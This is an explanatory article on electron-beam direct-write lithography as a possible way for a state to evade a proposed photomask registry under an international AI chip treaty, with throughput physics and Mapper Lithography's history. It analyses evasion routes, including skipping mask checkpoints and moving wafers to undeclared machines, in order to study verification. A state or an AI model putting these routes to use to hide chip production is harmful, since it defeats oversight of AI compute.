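# Maskless and electron-beam direct-write lithography as ways around photomask registries

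## What a photomask registry would check and how direct writing avoids it

Electron-beam direct-write lithography uses a beam of electrons to draw a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer straight from a data file. Nearly all chips in volume production come instead from optical lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned plate, the photomask, to copy the same pattern onto one wafer after another. Direct writing is a form of maskless lithography, which includes any method that patterns a wafer without a photomask. Chipmakers and laboratories have long used it for prototypes and very small runs, where a set of masks would cost more than the chips are worth.

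Training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and several researchers have proposed ways for an international arms-control treaty to track them, starting at the factories. One idea is a mask registry, which would record every set of photomasks, the chip design it carries and how a factory uses it. Inspectors could then compare what a factory prints with what it is allowed to print. Electron-beam writing uses no masks, so the registry would have none to record. But electron beams write far more slowly than light prints, so the loophole's usefulness to a government that wants to cheat depends mostly on how many chips it could make this way.

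### How masks print a chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a bare disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and builds the circuit on it as a stack of patterned layers. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film of metal or insulator over the whole wafer, and another adds a light-sensitive coating called the resist. The wafer then goes into a scanner, an optical machine that projects the mask's pattern onto the resist at a quarter of its original size. A developing chemical washes away part of the resist and leaves a stencil. The fab then either etches away the film through the stencil's openings or implants atoms through them to change how the silicon conducts. It strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer, which must line up with the one beneath to within a few nanometres. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the upper layers form the wiring between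 them.

A standard scanner exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time (Tom's Hardware, *Intel has championed High-NA EUV chipmaking tools*). A large AI processor can take up more than half of that field. The scanner repeats the exposure through the same mask across the wafer, which has room for about 80 such fields by area, and then on the next wafer.

In a fab, different chip designs at the same node (the label for a generation of manufacturing, such as 28 nm or 5 nm) go through much the same depositions, etches and implants. The difference between them is in the masks, which makes masks attractive to anyone who wants to control designs. An inspector would learn little about a chip by watching an etching machine, but could in principle get its whole layout from the masks.

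A 28 nm chip takes 30 to 40 masks, and chips at 14 nm and 10 nm take more than 70, according to AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*. The number rose because scanners then used 193 nm light, which was too coarse for the finest lines, so fabs had to split one layer's pattern across two or more masks and expose the wafer once through each. Aki Fujimura, head of the mask-software company D2S, recalled in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some chips needed over 100 masks before extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners arrived at around the 7 nm generation. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength, so it can print in one exposure what used to take several.

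TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, used EUV for more than ten layers of its 5 nm process, and its mask count fell from one node to the next for the first time. TSMC's graph of mask counts showed only relative numbers, so the totals are outsiders' estimates. The trade site SemiWiki estimated 78 masks for 7 nm and 70 for 5 nm. A writer at Cadence, which sells chip-design software, estimated from the same graph that 5 nm took about 75 masks and would have taken over 100 without EUV. A mask set, meaning all the masks needed to make one design, therefore has about 70 to 75 masks for a 5 nm chip, compared with about half that for a 28 nm chip. Fabs that cannot buy EUV scanners, chiefly those in China, have to go back to splitting layers across several masks to reach 7 nm, so they need more masks for a comparable chip.

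Prices are harder to pin down. PatentPC's *Chip Manufacturing Costs in 2025-2030* gives $30 million to $50 million for a 3 nm set, but this comes from a patent law firm's blog rather than a mask maker's quotation, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude. A 28 nm set should cost far less because it has half as many plates and no EUV masks. The trend is clearer. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that the cost of a mask set is rising much faster than the price of a wafer.

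Mask costs matter most to chipmakers with low volumes. A $40 million mask set adds $400 to the cost of each wafer if the fab prints 100,000 wafers with it, and $400,000 if it prints 100. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant on the same panel as Fujimura, gave the example of military electronics. There are only 19 B-2 bombers, so a new chip for the whole fleet means 19 chips plus replacements, and the masks are a significant expense even for a defence budget. Makers of such chips have a legitimate reason to want a maskless machine, and a treaty that treated every direct-write tool as evidence of cheating would get in their way.

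### How a registry would work

No published proposal appears to describe a mask registry in detail. The design is under discussion, so how it would work has to be inferred from what it would need to achieve.

A photomask registry would check a chip's design before any mask is made. Normally, a chip designer who has finished a layout sends the data to a mask shop, a step called tape-out. Under a registry, the designer would first file the layout, or enough of it for a review, with the treaty body. Reviewers would look for features of an AI chip, such as large arrays of circuits for multiplying matrices and connections for large amounts of fast memory, and would decide whether the treaty permits the design and in what quantity. The mask shop would then make the masks with a mask writer, which is itself an electron-beam machine working from a data file. In ordinary production, the slow electron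 beam draws each pattern once, on the mask, and a fast scanner copies it thousands of times.

Each finished mask would get an identifier tied to the filed design. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar when they seal containers of nuclear material, using seals that each have a unique identifier and show signs of tampering. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites these seals as a precedent for inspecting AI hardware. A label alone would prevent mistakes more than fraud, because a state that can make chips can also copy a label. Inspectors would therefore have to measure the pattern on a sample of masks and compare it with the filed design.

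The last check would take place in the fab, as the scanner loads a mask. A tamper-resistant reader there could record which mask went in, when, and how many wafers the scanner exposed through it. The log would measure production as well as identify masks. If a fab ran 1,000 wafers of a permitted 5 nm design, the log should show about 1,000 wafers for each of the design's 70 or so masks, plus a few that the fab stripped and exposed again.

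The number of masks to register looks manageable at the leading edge. Chip History's *Rubylith mask-making economics* counts 271 designs below 8 nm in 2018, which at 70 to 78 masks each comes to about 20,000 masks. Including older nodes would quickly add many more. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* lists more than 350 customer tape-outs for a single variant of its 28 nm process, or roughly 10,500 to 14,000 masks. Masks also wear out, and each replacement would need its own entry. A treaty body would be tempted to cover only advanced nodes and exempt 28 nm. That is reasonable as long as only very large amounts of computing power are dangerous, but less so if better AI methods make smaller amounts dangerous too.

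A registry that only matched masks to files would miss a kind of evasion that has already happened. Many chip companies own no fab and send their designs to an outside manufacturer, or foundry. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues, 2022) describes the security problems of this arrangement at length. The foundry has to trust its customer's account of who the chip is for. US export controls bar Huawei from TSMC's advanced processes, but it obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers there through other Chinese firms, Bitmain and Sophgo, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole*. Every mask in such a case could match its registered file, because the deception is about who the chip is for. The review at the filing stage would therefore have to cover the customer and the chip's function as well as its geometry.

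The closest existing law to a photomask registry is the US Foundry Due Diligence Rule. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, fabs and packaging companies that want to export logic chips at 16/14 nm or below without a licence must obtain attestations about the chips from approved designers, fabs or packagers. The rule shows that a government can make manufacturers vouch for what they print, but it applies to exports of finished chips and does not involve masks.

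### What treaty proposals would require of fabs

Published proposals approach fabs in different ways, but most start by counting what the fabs produce. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that an international consortium keep a directory of who owns every AI chip. The count would start on the production lines of advanced fabs, and in 2023 there were fewer than two dozen fabs at 14 nm or below. A chain of custody would then follow each wafer to the plants that cut and package it, and each chip to its final owner. If wafers or chips went missing, the last holder would be held responsible.

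*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focuses on what a fab might hide from such a count. Baker lists instruments on the chip-making machines to measure output, checks on purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of everything that passes through the fab's gates. He also borrows the nuclear term "design information verification", which means comparing the building, not the chip design, with its declared floor plan to find secret rooms. Baker offers the scheme as a demonstration that verification could work with familiar methods, and expressly not as a policy recommendation.

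Other proposals would inspect fabs and chips directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using inspectors, cameras and staff interviews in fabs, and having experts from each country evaluate chip designs and then test a few randomly chosen chips against them. These checks are meant to ensure that chips contain the monitoring hardware a treaty requires. Wasil and colleagues would also examine samples, possibly taken midway through production, and would estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines.

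The proposed requirement closest to a mask registry comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest that inspections could confirm that a fab makes only authorised chip designs, or no more than a maximum number of chips. They rate the technology for inspecting fabs as "medium", meaning that implementing it would take significant effort. Scher and Thiergart had judged fab inspections highly feasible within a year. The ratings may differ because they assume different goals for inspectors, since walking through a fab and counting machines is much easier than proving that no wafer carries a forbidden design.

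*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, turns some of this into articles. Monitoring of chip production "will start with fabrication" and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chip is in a declared data centre. Production of AI chips would stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. The draft leaves the methods to an annex that is still unwritten.

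None of these provisions names photomasks. The draft treaty covers "key inputs to chip production", and a mask could count as one, but the commentary's example is the EUV scanner. Masks are made before fabrication begins, so a monitoring system that starts at the first processing step would miss the mask shop unless the annex included it.

A mask registry is one possible way to enforce the rule that fabs make only authorised designs. An alternative already in the literature is to sample the product. If one wafer in a hundred carried a forbidden design, inspectors who drew 300 wafers at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Each sample takes labour, because somebody has to open up the chips and compare them with a file, whereas checking a mask covers every wafer that the fab later prints through it. But sampling can catch forbidden chips made without masks,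 which a registry would miss, provided those chips were in the pool from which inspectors drew.

### What direct writing skips

The registry thus rests on the assumption that every production chip needs a mask, and therefore that every lawful production chip needs a registered one. The chips that fill today's data centres do need masks, but direct writing can pattern a chip without one, so inspectors lose two checkpoints.

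A photomask registry would check for masks at two points, the mask shop and the scanner's mask loader, and direct writing avoids both. The fab orders no masks, so nobody outside it receives the layout and nothing prompts a filing. The machine takes its pattern from computer memory, so the loader's log shows no entry. A government that used masks could evade the first check by making them in secret, but it would still have to get them past the loader. With direct writing, the pattern is stored as a data file, which an operator can load, swap or erase without moving anything a camera could see.

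The electron beam replaces only the exposure step. The fab still has to buy blank wafers and, for each of dozens of layers, deposit a film, spread resist, develop it, and etch or implant. It then has to test the chips, cut them apart, package them and, for most AI processors, join them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that only a few companies make. Shavit's chain of custody would still detect such a wafer, and so would Baker's output meters if they were installed on the etching and deposition machines. In a declared fab, one that its government has reported to the treaty body and opened to inspection, the loader log becomes useful again once inspectors compare it with a count of wafers. If a thousand wafers had been etched seventy times with no matching exposures in the scanners, the fab would have to explain the discrepancy.

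All of this assumes that inspectors know about the direct-write machine. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating output by counting lithography machines, but the estimate will be wrong if the count includes only optical scanners. Shavit's hope of spotting new fabs through the trade in lithography equipment has the same weakness if only scanner sales are tracked. The machine could also be outside the room that inspectors visit. Two fabs belonging to SMIC, China's leading foundry, are connected by what SemiAnalysis calls a wafer bridge, an overhead track that carries wafers automatically between the buildings, so they operate as one continuous cleanroom. A wafer could leave a declared building on such a track, be patterned next door and return for etching. Baker's comparison of the building with its floor plan might catch this, but a reader on the mask loader would not.

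## Why electron beams write wafers slowly

The beam of a direct-write machine is sharp enough for advanced chips. *E-beam Lithography @ DTU Danchip*, a 2015 lecture by Greibe at the Technical University of Denmark, gives a minimum line width of about 10 nm for a machine of this type. A standard EUV scanner prints features down to 13 nm, according to LaPedus in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*. But the electron beam is slow, for mostly physical reasons.

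### Exposing resist point by point

An electron-beam machine draws electrons from a source, accelerates them through thousands of volts and focuses them onto a tiny spot on the wafer. Depending on the resist, the areas they hit become easier or harder for the developer to wash away, according to *Electron beam lithography* on the University of Michigan's LNF Wiki.

Each spot of resist needs a certain dose, or electric charge per unit area, to be exposed. Engineers measure dose in microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²), and one microcoulomb is about six trillion electrons. The beam must stay on a spot until it delivers that dose, so the time per spot is the dose times the spot's area, divided by the beam current.

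Suppose the dose is 100 µC/cm², the spots are 10 nm apart, and the beam current is 15 nanoamperes (nA), which Slot, Wieland and colleagues give in *MAPPER* as typical of a scanning electron microscope. Each spot then needs about 620 electrons, which the beam delivers in 7 billionths of a second. But a 300 mm wafer has room for about 700 trillion such spots, so exposing all of them would take 55 days for a single layer.

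A scanner is faster because the mask holds the whole pattern, so light can carry a large part of it to the wafer at once. In *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?*, the lithography researcher Chris Mack estimates that an immersion scanner writes about 100 billion pixels in parallel. Such a scanner uses 193 nm light and keeps a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. It lights a strip 26 mm by 8 mm and sweeps it across the rest of the field in a fraction of a second.

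Without a mask, the machine has to receive the pattern as a stream of instructions that turn the beam on and off. Adding beams speeds up writing, but even ambitious designs have fewer than a million. In *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing* (2013), Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner describe a mask writer with 262,144 beams from their own company, IMS Nanofabrication of Vienna, and a wafer writer with about 650,000 beams that the Dutch company Mapper Lithography was planning.

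### The time to write one layer

A multi-beam machine of this kind sweeps its whole array of beams over the wafer and switches off those that are passing over places the pattern leaves blank. The time it needs for one layer is

T = D × A / I

where T is the time in seconds, D the dose in µC/cm², A the area in square centimetres and I the current in microamperes (µA) when every beam is on. Switching beams off saves no time, because the array still has to cross the blank areas at the same speed. Pradelles, Reche and colleagues, in *Multiple e-beam direct write enters pre-production mode*, observed this on a Mapper machine, which took one hour to expose a 300 mm wafer whatever the density of the pattern.

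A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². At an illustrative dose of 100 µC/cm², it needs 70,700 µC of charge. A machine that delivers 1 µA of beam current takes 70,700 seconds, or about 20 hours. At 175 µA the time falls to 6.7 minutes, and at 2,000 µA to 35 seconds. Each of these times is for patterning one layer on one wafer, and a finished chip needs dozens of layers. The times also exclude loading and aligning the wafer.

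The results are close to machine makers' published figures. Mapper aimed for 10 wafers an hour, or one every 6 minutes, from a machine delivering about 175 µA. Platzgummer and colleagues wrote that 100 wafers an hour, or one every 36 seconds, would take more than 2 mA.

The agreement with Mapper is partly luck, because the company planned around a different dose. In their 2008 design, Slot and colleagues assumed 30 µC/cm² and 69 fields per wafer, with a total area of 592 cm². They planned to scan each field twice in case some of the beams failed, which doubled the charge to about 35,500 microcoulombs. At 150 µA that takes just under four minutes, which gives their figure of 15 wafers an hour before overhead. Their stated goal was more than 10 wafers an hour.

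A single-beam machine can save time by steering the beam only to the areas that need exposure. Its writing time is the time given by the same equation multiplied by the pattern density, the fraction of the wafer that the beam has to expose. Platzgummer and colleagues put the average current of the best single-beam mask writers of 2013 at about 0.1 µA. Exposing a whole wafer at that current and 100 µC/cm² would take about eight days. If the pattern covered only 5 per cent of the wafer, the beam would need about ten hours, plus time to move and settle between shapes. Most layers are much denser than that. A fab can choose a resist that needs exposure only where the pattern is, or only where it isn't, so the beam rarely has to expose much more than half the wafer, but exposing half would still take about four days per layer.

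### How much charge a resist needs

The dose in the equation varies widely between resists. Platzgummer and colleagues used 100 µC/cm² for a production-worthy resist at a beam energy of 50 kiloelectronvolts, the energy electrons gain when accelerated through 50 kilovolts (kV). That resist is chemically amplified, meaning that the electrons release acid and each acid molecule sets off many further reactions. HSQ, a resist that laboratories like for its sharp lines, needed about 1,000 µC/cm². At 1 µA, a wafer coated in it would take more than eight days per layer, and Platzgummer and colleagues consider HSQ useful only for tests.

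Much more sensitive resists exist. In *Performance of a high resolution chemically amplified electron beam resist*, Yang, Frommhold and colleagues (2016) measured 18.7 µC/cm² for a new resist at 20 kV, using squares 50 micrometres wide, far larger than a chip's fine features. When they drew lines 38 nm apart at 30 kV, the charge averaged over lines and gaps was about 34 µC/cm². For lines 28 nm apart at 100 kV, it was about 174 µC/cm². It is therefore reasonable to assume 100 µC/cm² for fine patterns, though a particular process could need a few times more or less.

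Part of that increase comes from the beam energy. Fast electrons pass through the thin resist and leave most of their energy in the silicon below, so it takes more of them to expose the resist. JEOL's *Photomask / Direct Write Lithography Documents* describes tests on a polystyrene resist in which very small dots needed a tenth as much charge at 5 kV as at 50 kV. Yang and colleagues found the charge needed per unit length of line was about three times higher at 100 kV than at 30 kV, but hardly changed between 30 and 50 kV. They used a different machine at a different laboratory for each energy, so their results show the direction of the effect better than its size.

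Lower beam energy might make writing faster, but it also widens the lines because slow electrons scatter more as they enter the resist. Yang and colleagues got their finest lines, 12.5 nm wide, at 100 kV.

Beam energy also affects how much the wafer heats up. Slot and colleagues calculated that a current of 150 µA deposits 15 watts at 100 kV but only 0.75 watts at 5 kV. Heat expands the wafer, which worsens overlay, the error in aligning one layer with the layer beneath it. Silicon grows by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree, which stretches a 26 mm field by nearly 70 nm. Mapper's design allowed an overlay error of 8 nm, so a tenth of a degree of uneven warming would use up most of the allowance unless the machine corrected for it. Mapper chose 5 kV to limit this heating.

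### Limits on raising the current

According to the equation, doubling the current doubles the writing speed. But electrons are negatively charged, so they repel one another. As the current in a beam rises, the electrons travel closer together and push each other off course, which blurs the spot on the wafer. Slot and colleagues give 0.2 µA as the typical maximum for one beam at a resolution of 45 nm. To deliver 150 µA, a machine would need at least 750 beams.

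Mapper planned for far more beams than that because the brightness of the electron source also limits how much current the machine can concentrate into a small spot. Slot and colleagues calculated that each beam could carry 12 nA in a spot 31 nm wide, so they needed 13,000 beams. Their calculation assumed a source ten times as bright as the one in their demonstration machine. They also gave each beam its own miniature set of lenses so that the beams did not pass through a shared focus, where the repulsion would be worst.

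IMS sends 262,144 beams through one column of lenses, which carries at most 1 µA in total, or about 4 trillionths of an ampere per beam. That is enough to write a photomask in about ten hours. For wafers, Platzgummer and colleagues said that engineers would have to make the columns small enough to fit 50 to 100 above a single wafer, which would bring the total current to about 200 µA. A chipmaker would then have to run 10 to 20 of these machines side by side to reach 2 mA. The figure of 35 seconds per wafer is therefore for the whole cluster, and each machine would take several minutes per wafer. In 2013, every group that Platzgummer's team surveyed was still trying to show that a column could write well at 1 to 4 µA.

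### Too few electrons per feature

A more sensitive resist would shorten the writing time without more current, but it worsens the effect of shot noise, the random variation in how many electrons land on each spot. If a beam delivers N electrons on average, the number typically varies by about the square root of N. With 100 electrons the variation is 10 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 1 per cent. Spots that receive too few electrons may not develop properly, and the edges of lines come out rough.

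Slot and colleagues set their dose so that shot noise would change it by no more than 5 per cent at three standard deviations. This required about 4,000 electrons in each square of 45 by 45 nm, a dose of about 30 µC/cm². If the smallest feature shrinks to half the width, the same 4,000 electrons must land in a quarter of the area, and the dose rises to 120 µC/cm².

The fastest resist that Yang and colleagues mention needs only 2.06 µC/cm² at 20 kV, so at 1 µA it would cut the time for a wafer from 20 hours to about 25 minutes. But at that dose a square 20 nm wide receives an average of only about 50 electrons, with a standard deviation of 14 per cent. The finest pattern the resist resolved had lines 20 nm wide with 40 nm gaps.

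Mask makers have had to raise their doses for the same reason. SPIE's *A multibeam mask writer for nodes of 11nm or less* gives a dose of about 50 µC/cm² for masks at the 11 nm half-pitch node and about 100 µC/cm² at 6 nm. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring patterns. Masks are easier to write than wafers because their features are four times as large as the ones they print.

A government making chips in secret might accept more faulty ones than a commercial fab would, but the statistics suggest that this would not let it write much faster. Mack works through an example in which a spot fails if it receives less than half the intended number of exposure events, such as chemical changes in the resist. To keep failures to one in a billion, the average number of events has to be six standard deviations above the point of failure, which requires 144 events per spot. Allowing a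 thousand times as many failures, or one in a million, would only lower that to about 90. This would cut writing time by less than 40 per cent, and a processor with tens of billions of transistors would have tens of thousands of faults.

### Getting the pattern to the beams

A multi-beam machine also needs data to switch each beam on and off at the right time. To place the edges of 45 nm features accurately, Slot and colleagues divided the pattern into pixels 2.25 nm wide. A field of 26 by 33 mm then has 170 trillion pixels, or about 21 terabytes at one bit per pixel. The machine had 1.7 seconds to scan a field, so it had to process 100 trillion pixels a second, or 7.6 billion for each beam.

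Ordinary wiring could not carry so much data to the beams, so Mapper's engineers sent the pattern as light, with a separate signal for each beam. The light fell on a detector next to the beam's path, and a small circuit there changed the voltage that deflected the beam. When the light was off, the beam bent into a metal plate, and when it was on, the beam went straight through to the wafer.

This limit has eased more than the others as electronics have improved. SPIE's *Multiple-electron-beam direct-write comes of age* lists affordable data rates of a gigabit per second among the developments that made fast direct writing plausible. But Platzgummer and colleagues expected a machine that writes 100 wafers an hour to need substantial investment in its data path. Finer patterns need smaller pixels, and halving a pixel's width quadruples the data per wafer.

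### Tennant's law

In the 1990s Donald Tennant compared the speed and resolution of many lithography methods and found a steep trade-off between them. He published the comparison in 1999 in "Limits of Conventional Lithography", a chapter of the book *Nanotechnology*. The relationship, now called Tennant's law, is

throughput = k × R⁵

where throughput is the area that a machine writes per second, R is its resolution in nanometres and k is a constant that reflects the technology of the time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law, Part 2* puts k at about 4.3 per cubic nanometre per second in 1995. With that value, a machine with a resolution of 100 nm would need 19 days to write a 300 mm wafer. At 50 nm it would be 32 times slower and would need about 20 months.

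Mack attributes two of the five powers to geometry, because halving the size of a pixel quadruples the number to write, and the other three to shot noise. The machine has to cause a fixed number of events in each pixel's volume of resist. Halving the pixel in all three dimensions cuts that volume to an eighth, so the beam has to dwell eight times as long.

The same result follows from T = D × A / I. When R halves, the dose has to rise eightfold to produce the same number of events in each smaller volume. The spot also shrinks to a quarter of its area, so it carries a quarter of the current if the current per unit area is already at the machine's maximum. With eight times the dose and a quarter of the current, writing the same area takes 32 times as long.

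A multi-beam machine can recover part of this loss. If its designers add beams as fast as the spots shrink, the total current stays the same and only the higher dose slows the machine. Mack likewise concludes that even with this much parallel writing, throughput falls eightfold each time the resolution improves twofold, unless the writing intensity also rises.

Tennant's law describes a pattern in old data, and its constant is not an upper limit on writing speed. With the 1995 constant, a machine with 45 nm resolution would need more than two years to write a wafer that Mapper planned to write in four minutes. The exponent is more useful because it implies that a machine's speed at 28 nm is a poor guide to its speed at 5 nm. A direct-write tool that produces older chips at a tolerable rate could be many times slower on the fine layers of an advanced AI processor.

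### How fast scanners print

Optical scanners did not follow Tennant's law for decades, partly because they print so many pixels at once and partly because their light sources were bright enough that the dose did not limit their speed. ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's scanners, rates its NXT:2050i immersion scanner at 295 wafers an hour in *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*. The later NXT:2100i has the same rating, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* claims 5 per cent more for that model, or about 310 an hour. These are maximum rates, but fabs can get fairly close to them. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* reports more than 6,000 wafers in a day, an average of more than 250 an hour.

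EUV scanners are somewhat slower. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists 220 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E, its main production model, although the chief executive gives 230 in the same document. The newer EXE:5200B, which prints finer features, processes 175. Speed depends on the dose here too. The trade journalist Paul van Gerven reports the NXE:3800E's speed at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and Tom's Hardware gives the EXE:5200B's at 50. EUV light is scarce enough that shot noise now limits these scanners as well, so they face the same trade-off between speed and resolution as electron-beam tools, but at far higher speeds.

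The direct-write times in the table below are calculated from the equation for a full sweep of the wafer at a dose of 100 µC/cm², excluding loading and alignment. The scanner figures are ASML's ratings.

| Machine | Time per wafer-layer | Wafer-layers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Single electron beam, 15 nA | 55 days | 0.0008 |
| Multi-beam column, 1 µA | 20 hours | 0.05 |
| Multi-beam machine, 175 µA | 6.7 minutes | 9 |
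| Cluster of multi-beam machines, 2 mA | 35 seconds | 102 |
| EXE:5200B EUV scanner | 21 seconds | 175 |
| NXE:3800E EUV scanner | 16 seconds | 220 |
| NXT:2050i immersion scanner | 12 seconds | 295 |

A fab can make up for slow machines by running more of them. To match one immersion scanner, it would need about 30 machines each writing 10 wafers an hour, or nearly 6,000 columns of 1 µA each. A government that wanted only a small secret supply of chips would not need to match a scanner, but it would still need machines with far more current than a laboratory's single beam.

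## Mapper Lithography, 2000 to 2019

Mapper Lithography, a company in the Dutch city of Delft, spent 18 years trying to make direct writing fast enough for volume production. It planned a machine that would deliver about 170 µA of beam current and write ten wafers an hour, but never finished it. The slower machines it did build wrote 28 nm patterns on full-size wafers at roughly an hour per layer. Mapper was still trying to speed them up when it went bankrupt in December 2018.

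The idea for Mapper came from Delft University of Technology, where Pieter Kruit, a professor of particle optics, worked on electron-beam chipmaking in the 1990s. Two of his students, Marco Wieland and Bert Jan Kampherbeek, founded the company in 2000, according to an article on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity. Their early money came from the electronics company Philips and from Arthur del Prado, founder of the chip-equipment maker ASM International.

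### From one source to thousands of beams

In Mapper's machine, a single electron source emits a spreading cone of electrons. A collimator lens turns the cone into a wide parallel stream, which hits a plate with about 13,000 holes. Each hole lets one beam through. The beams then travel to the wafer, each through its own column of tiny silicon lenses, which Mapper made with chipmaking methods.

The first of these lenses focuses each beam into a hole in the blanker, the chip whose light-driven switches turn the beams on and off. Each beam that gets through the blanker then reaches a final lens, which focuses it onto the resist.

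While the stage carries the wafer forward, electrodes sweep all the beams from side to side over 2 micrometres (µm), so each beam writes a stripe 2 µm wide. The full design had 13,260 beams, whose stripes would together span 26.5 mm, just over the width of a scanner's field. One pass of the stage would write a whole column of full-size fields. The stage then returns to the start of the next column, and while it does, the machine measures the height of the wafer to correct the focus. The machine also aligns each column separately, using marks from earlier layers. To keep costs down, Mapper based the alignment sensor on the optical head of a DVD player.

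The design needed about 170 µA at the wafer, which is hard to get from one source through 13,260 small spots. Mapper therefore split each beam again into 49 weaker ones, arranged seven by seven, each with its own switch. A full machine would have 649,740 beams, each carrying about a quarter of a nanoampere.

Mapper's first product, the FLX-1200, used only the central tenth of this array, but its roughly 65,000 beams were still more than the original design had. If its current was also a tenth of the target, or 17 µA, the equation T = D × A / I gives 69 minutes per wafer at a dose of 100 µC/cm². This is close to Mapper's own target for the product, one wafer an hour at the 28 nm node.

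The full array was supposed to write ten wafers an hour from a unit measuring 1.1 by 1.65 metres. A cluster of ten units would write 100 wafers an hour and take up about 18 square metres, excluding service space. Wenxuecity reports a price of about $10 million per machine. Mapper argued that a cluster would cost chipmakers less than EUV scanners or splitting each layer across several masks.

### Results at CEA-Leti

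Mapper began with far fewer beams. In 2007 a demonstration machine wrote 45 nm half-pitch patterns with 110 beams, each switched separately. Mapper then built a version for 300 mm wafers and in 2009 shipped one to TSMC and another to CEA-Leti, a research institute in Grenoble, France. According to Wenxuecity, TSMC later gave up on the technology because it was too slow. CEA-Leti later installed the FLX-1200, and most of the published results come from there.

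The table below lists the main tests. Line-width variation and overlay are given at three standard deviations, a range that should include nearly all measurements. Stitching error is the misalignment where the stripes of neighbouring beams meet.

| FLX-1200 test | Half-pitch of lines | Line-width variation | Stitching error | Overlay error | Time per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the full column was working | 28 nm node patterns | 2.5 nm | not given | 7 nm, without unloading the wafer | 2 hours, with overhead |
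| August 2017, full column | 42 nm | 8 nm | 12 nm | 15 nm, with corrections | 85 minutes |
| Standard test, 100 small fields | 60 nm | under 10 nm | 15 nm | 25 nm | under 1 hour |

The machine's write times came closest to Mapper's plan. In August 2017 the machine had reached 80 per cent of the beam current that Mapper wanted for its next model, the FLX-1300. At that current it needed 85 minutes to write one layer on a wafer, more than 400 times as long as an immersion scanner needs. The full current would have cut this to 68 minutes. A 28 nm chip has 30 to 40 mask layers, so at 85 minutes each, writing all of them on one wafer would take about two days.

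In the standard test, which took under an hour, Mapper's machine exposed 100 fields of 5 by 5 mm, a total of 25 cm², or about 3.5 per cent of the wafer. A full wafer may not have taken much longer, because the machine sweeps blank areas as slowly as patterned ones. The accuracy figures, though, cover only a small sample of the wafer, written in lines coarser than the finest at the 28 nm node.

Line widths varied more once the whole column was working. In one test on 60 nm lines, engineers took 824 microscope images, each of a pattern written by a different group of 49 beams, and again found a variation of 8 nm. Most of it came from differences between the groups, so good results from a few beams are weak evidence about a machine with thousands. Lithographers commonly aim for a variation of about a tenth of the line width, and 8 nm is nearly a fifth of the width of a 42 nm line.

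Stitching errors matter because the seams are so close together. A field 26 mm wide with a seam every 2 µm has about 13,000 seams, and an error of 15 nm moves one side of a 45 nm line by a third of its width. Mapper's software overlapped neighbouring stripes slightly and faded one into the other, which softens the step but doesn't correct the line's position.

For the 7 nm overlay result, the machine wrote half of a grid of dots, then wrote the other half with the wafer still in place. Engineers measured the shift at 480 places within a 100 by 100 mm square and found 7 nm in one direction and 5 nm in the other. But in a fab, the wafer leaves the machine between layers for etching and deposition, and a scanner may have printed the layer below. Mapper said the FLX-1200 could reach 15 nm once engineers had calibrated the mirrors that track the stage and matched the machine to the others in the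 fab. The standard test gave 25 nm.

Mapper's 2008 design allowed an overlay error of 8 nm for 45 nm features, a little under a fifth of the half-pitch. The finest wiring at the 28 nm node also has a half-pitch of about 45 nm. At the 5 nm node the half-pitch is about 15 nm, so the same proportion would allow an error of less than 3 nm. An error of 25 nm is therefore about three times too large for the critical layers of a 28 nm chip and about nine times too large for those of a 5 nm chip. Upper wiring layers are coarser and can tolerate more.

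Preparing the data also took time. Electrons scatter in the resist and partly expose neighbouring shapes, so software has to adjust the dose of each shape in advance. For one full-field wiring layer of a 28 nm chip, the corrections and checks took 37 hours. This is a much smaller obstacle than writing the wafers, because a fab would do it only once per layer of a design and could shorten it by using more computers.

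### Bankruptcy and the American rescue plan

By early 2018 Mapper had raised more than €200 million, according to Wenxuecity, and was running out of money. Del Prado, one of its two large backers, had died in 2016 and left his fortune to cancer research. The other, the Russian state investment fund Rusnano, had invested €40 million in 2012 and later held 27.5 per cent of the company. The Dutch government had lent tens of millions. The newspaper NRC found that Mapper's accountant had warned every year that the company might not survive, according to Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet wellicht doorstart* (2018).

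Kampherbeek looked for investors in Japan, Singapore, the United States and Beijing, while Wieland went to Chengdu, China. The most promising offer came from the US military. It first worked with a contractor to save Mapper, but the plan fell through, according to a reconstruction by NRC. The trade journalist Paul van Gerven summarised the reconstruction in *Pentagon pushed for ASML’s acquisition of Mapper* for the Dutch magazine Bits&Chips.

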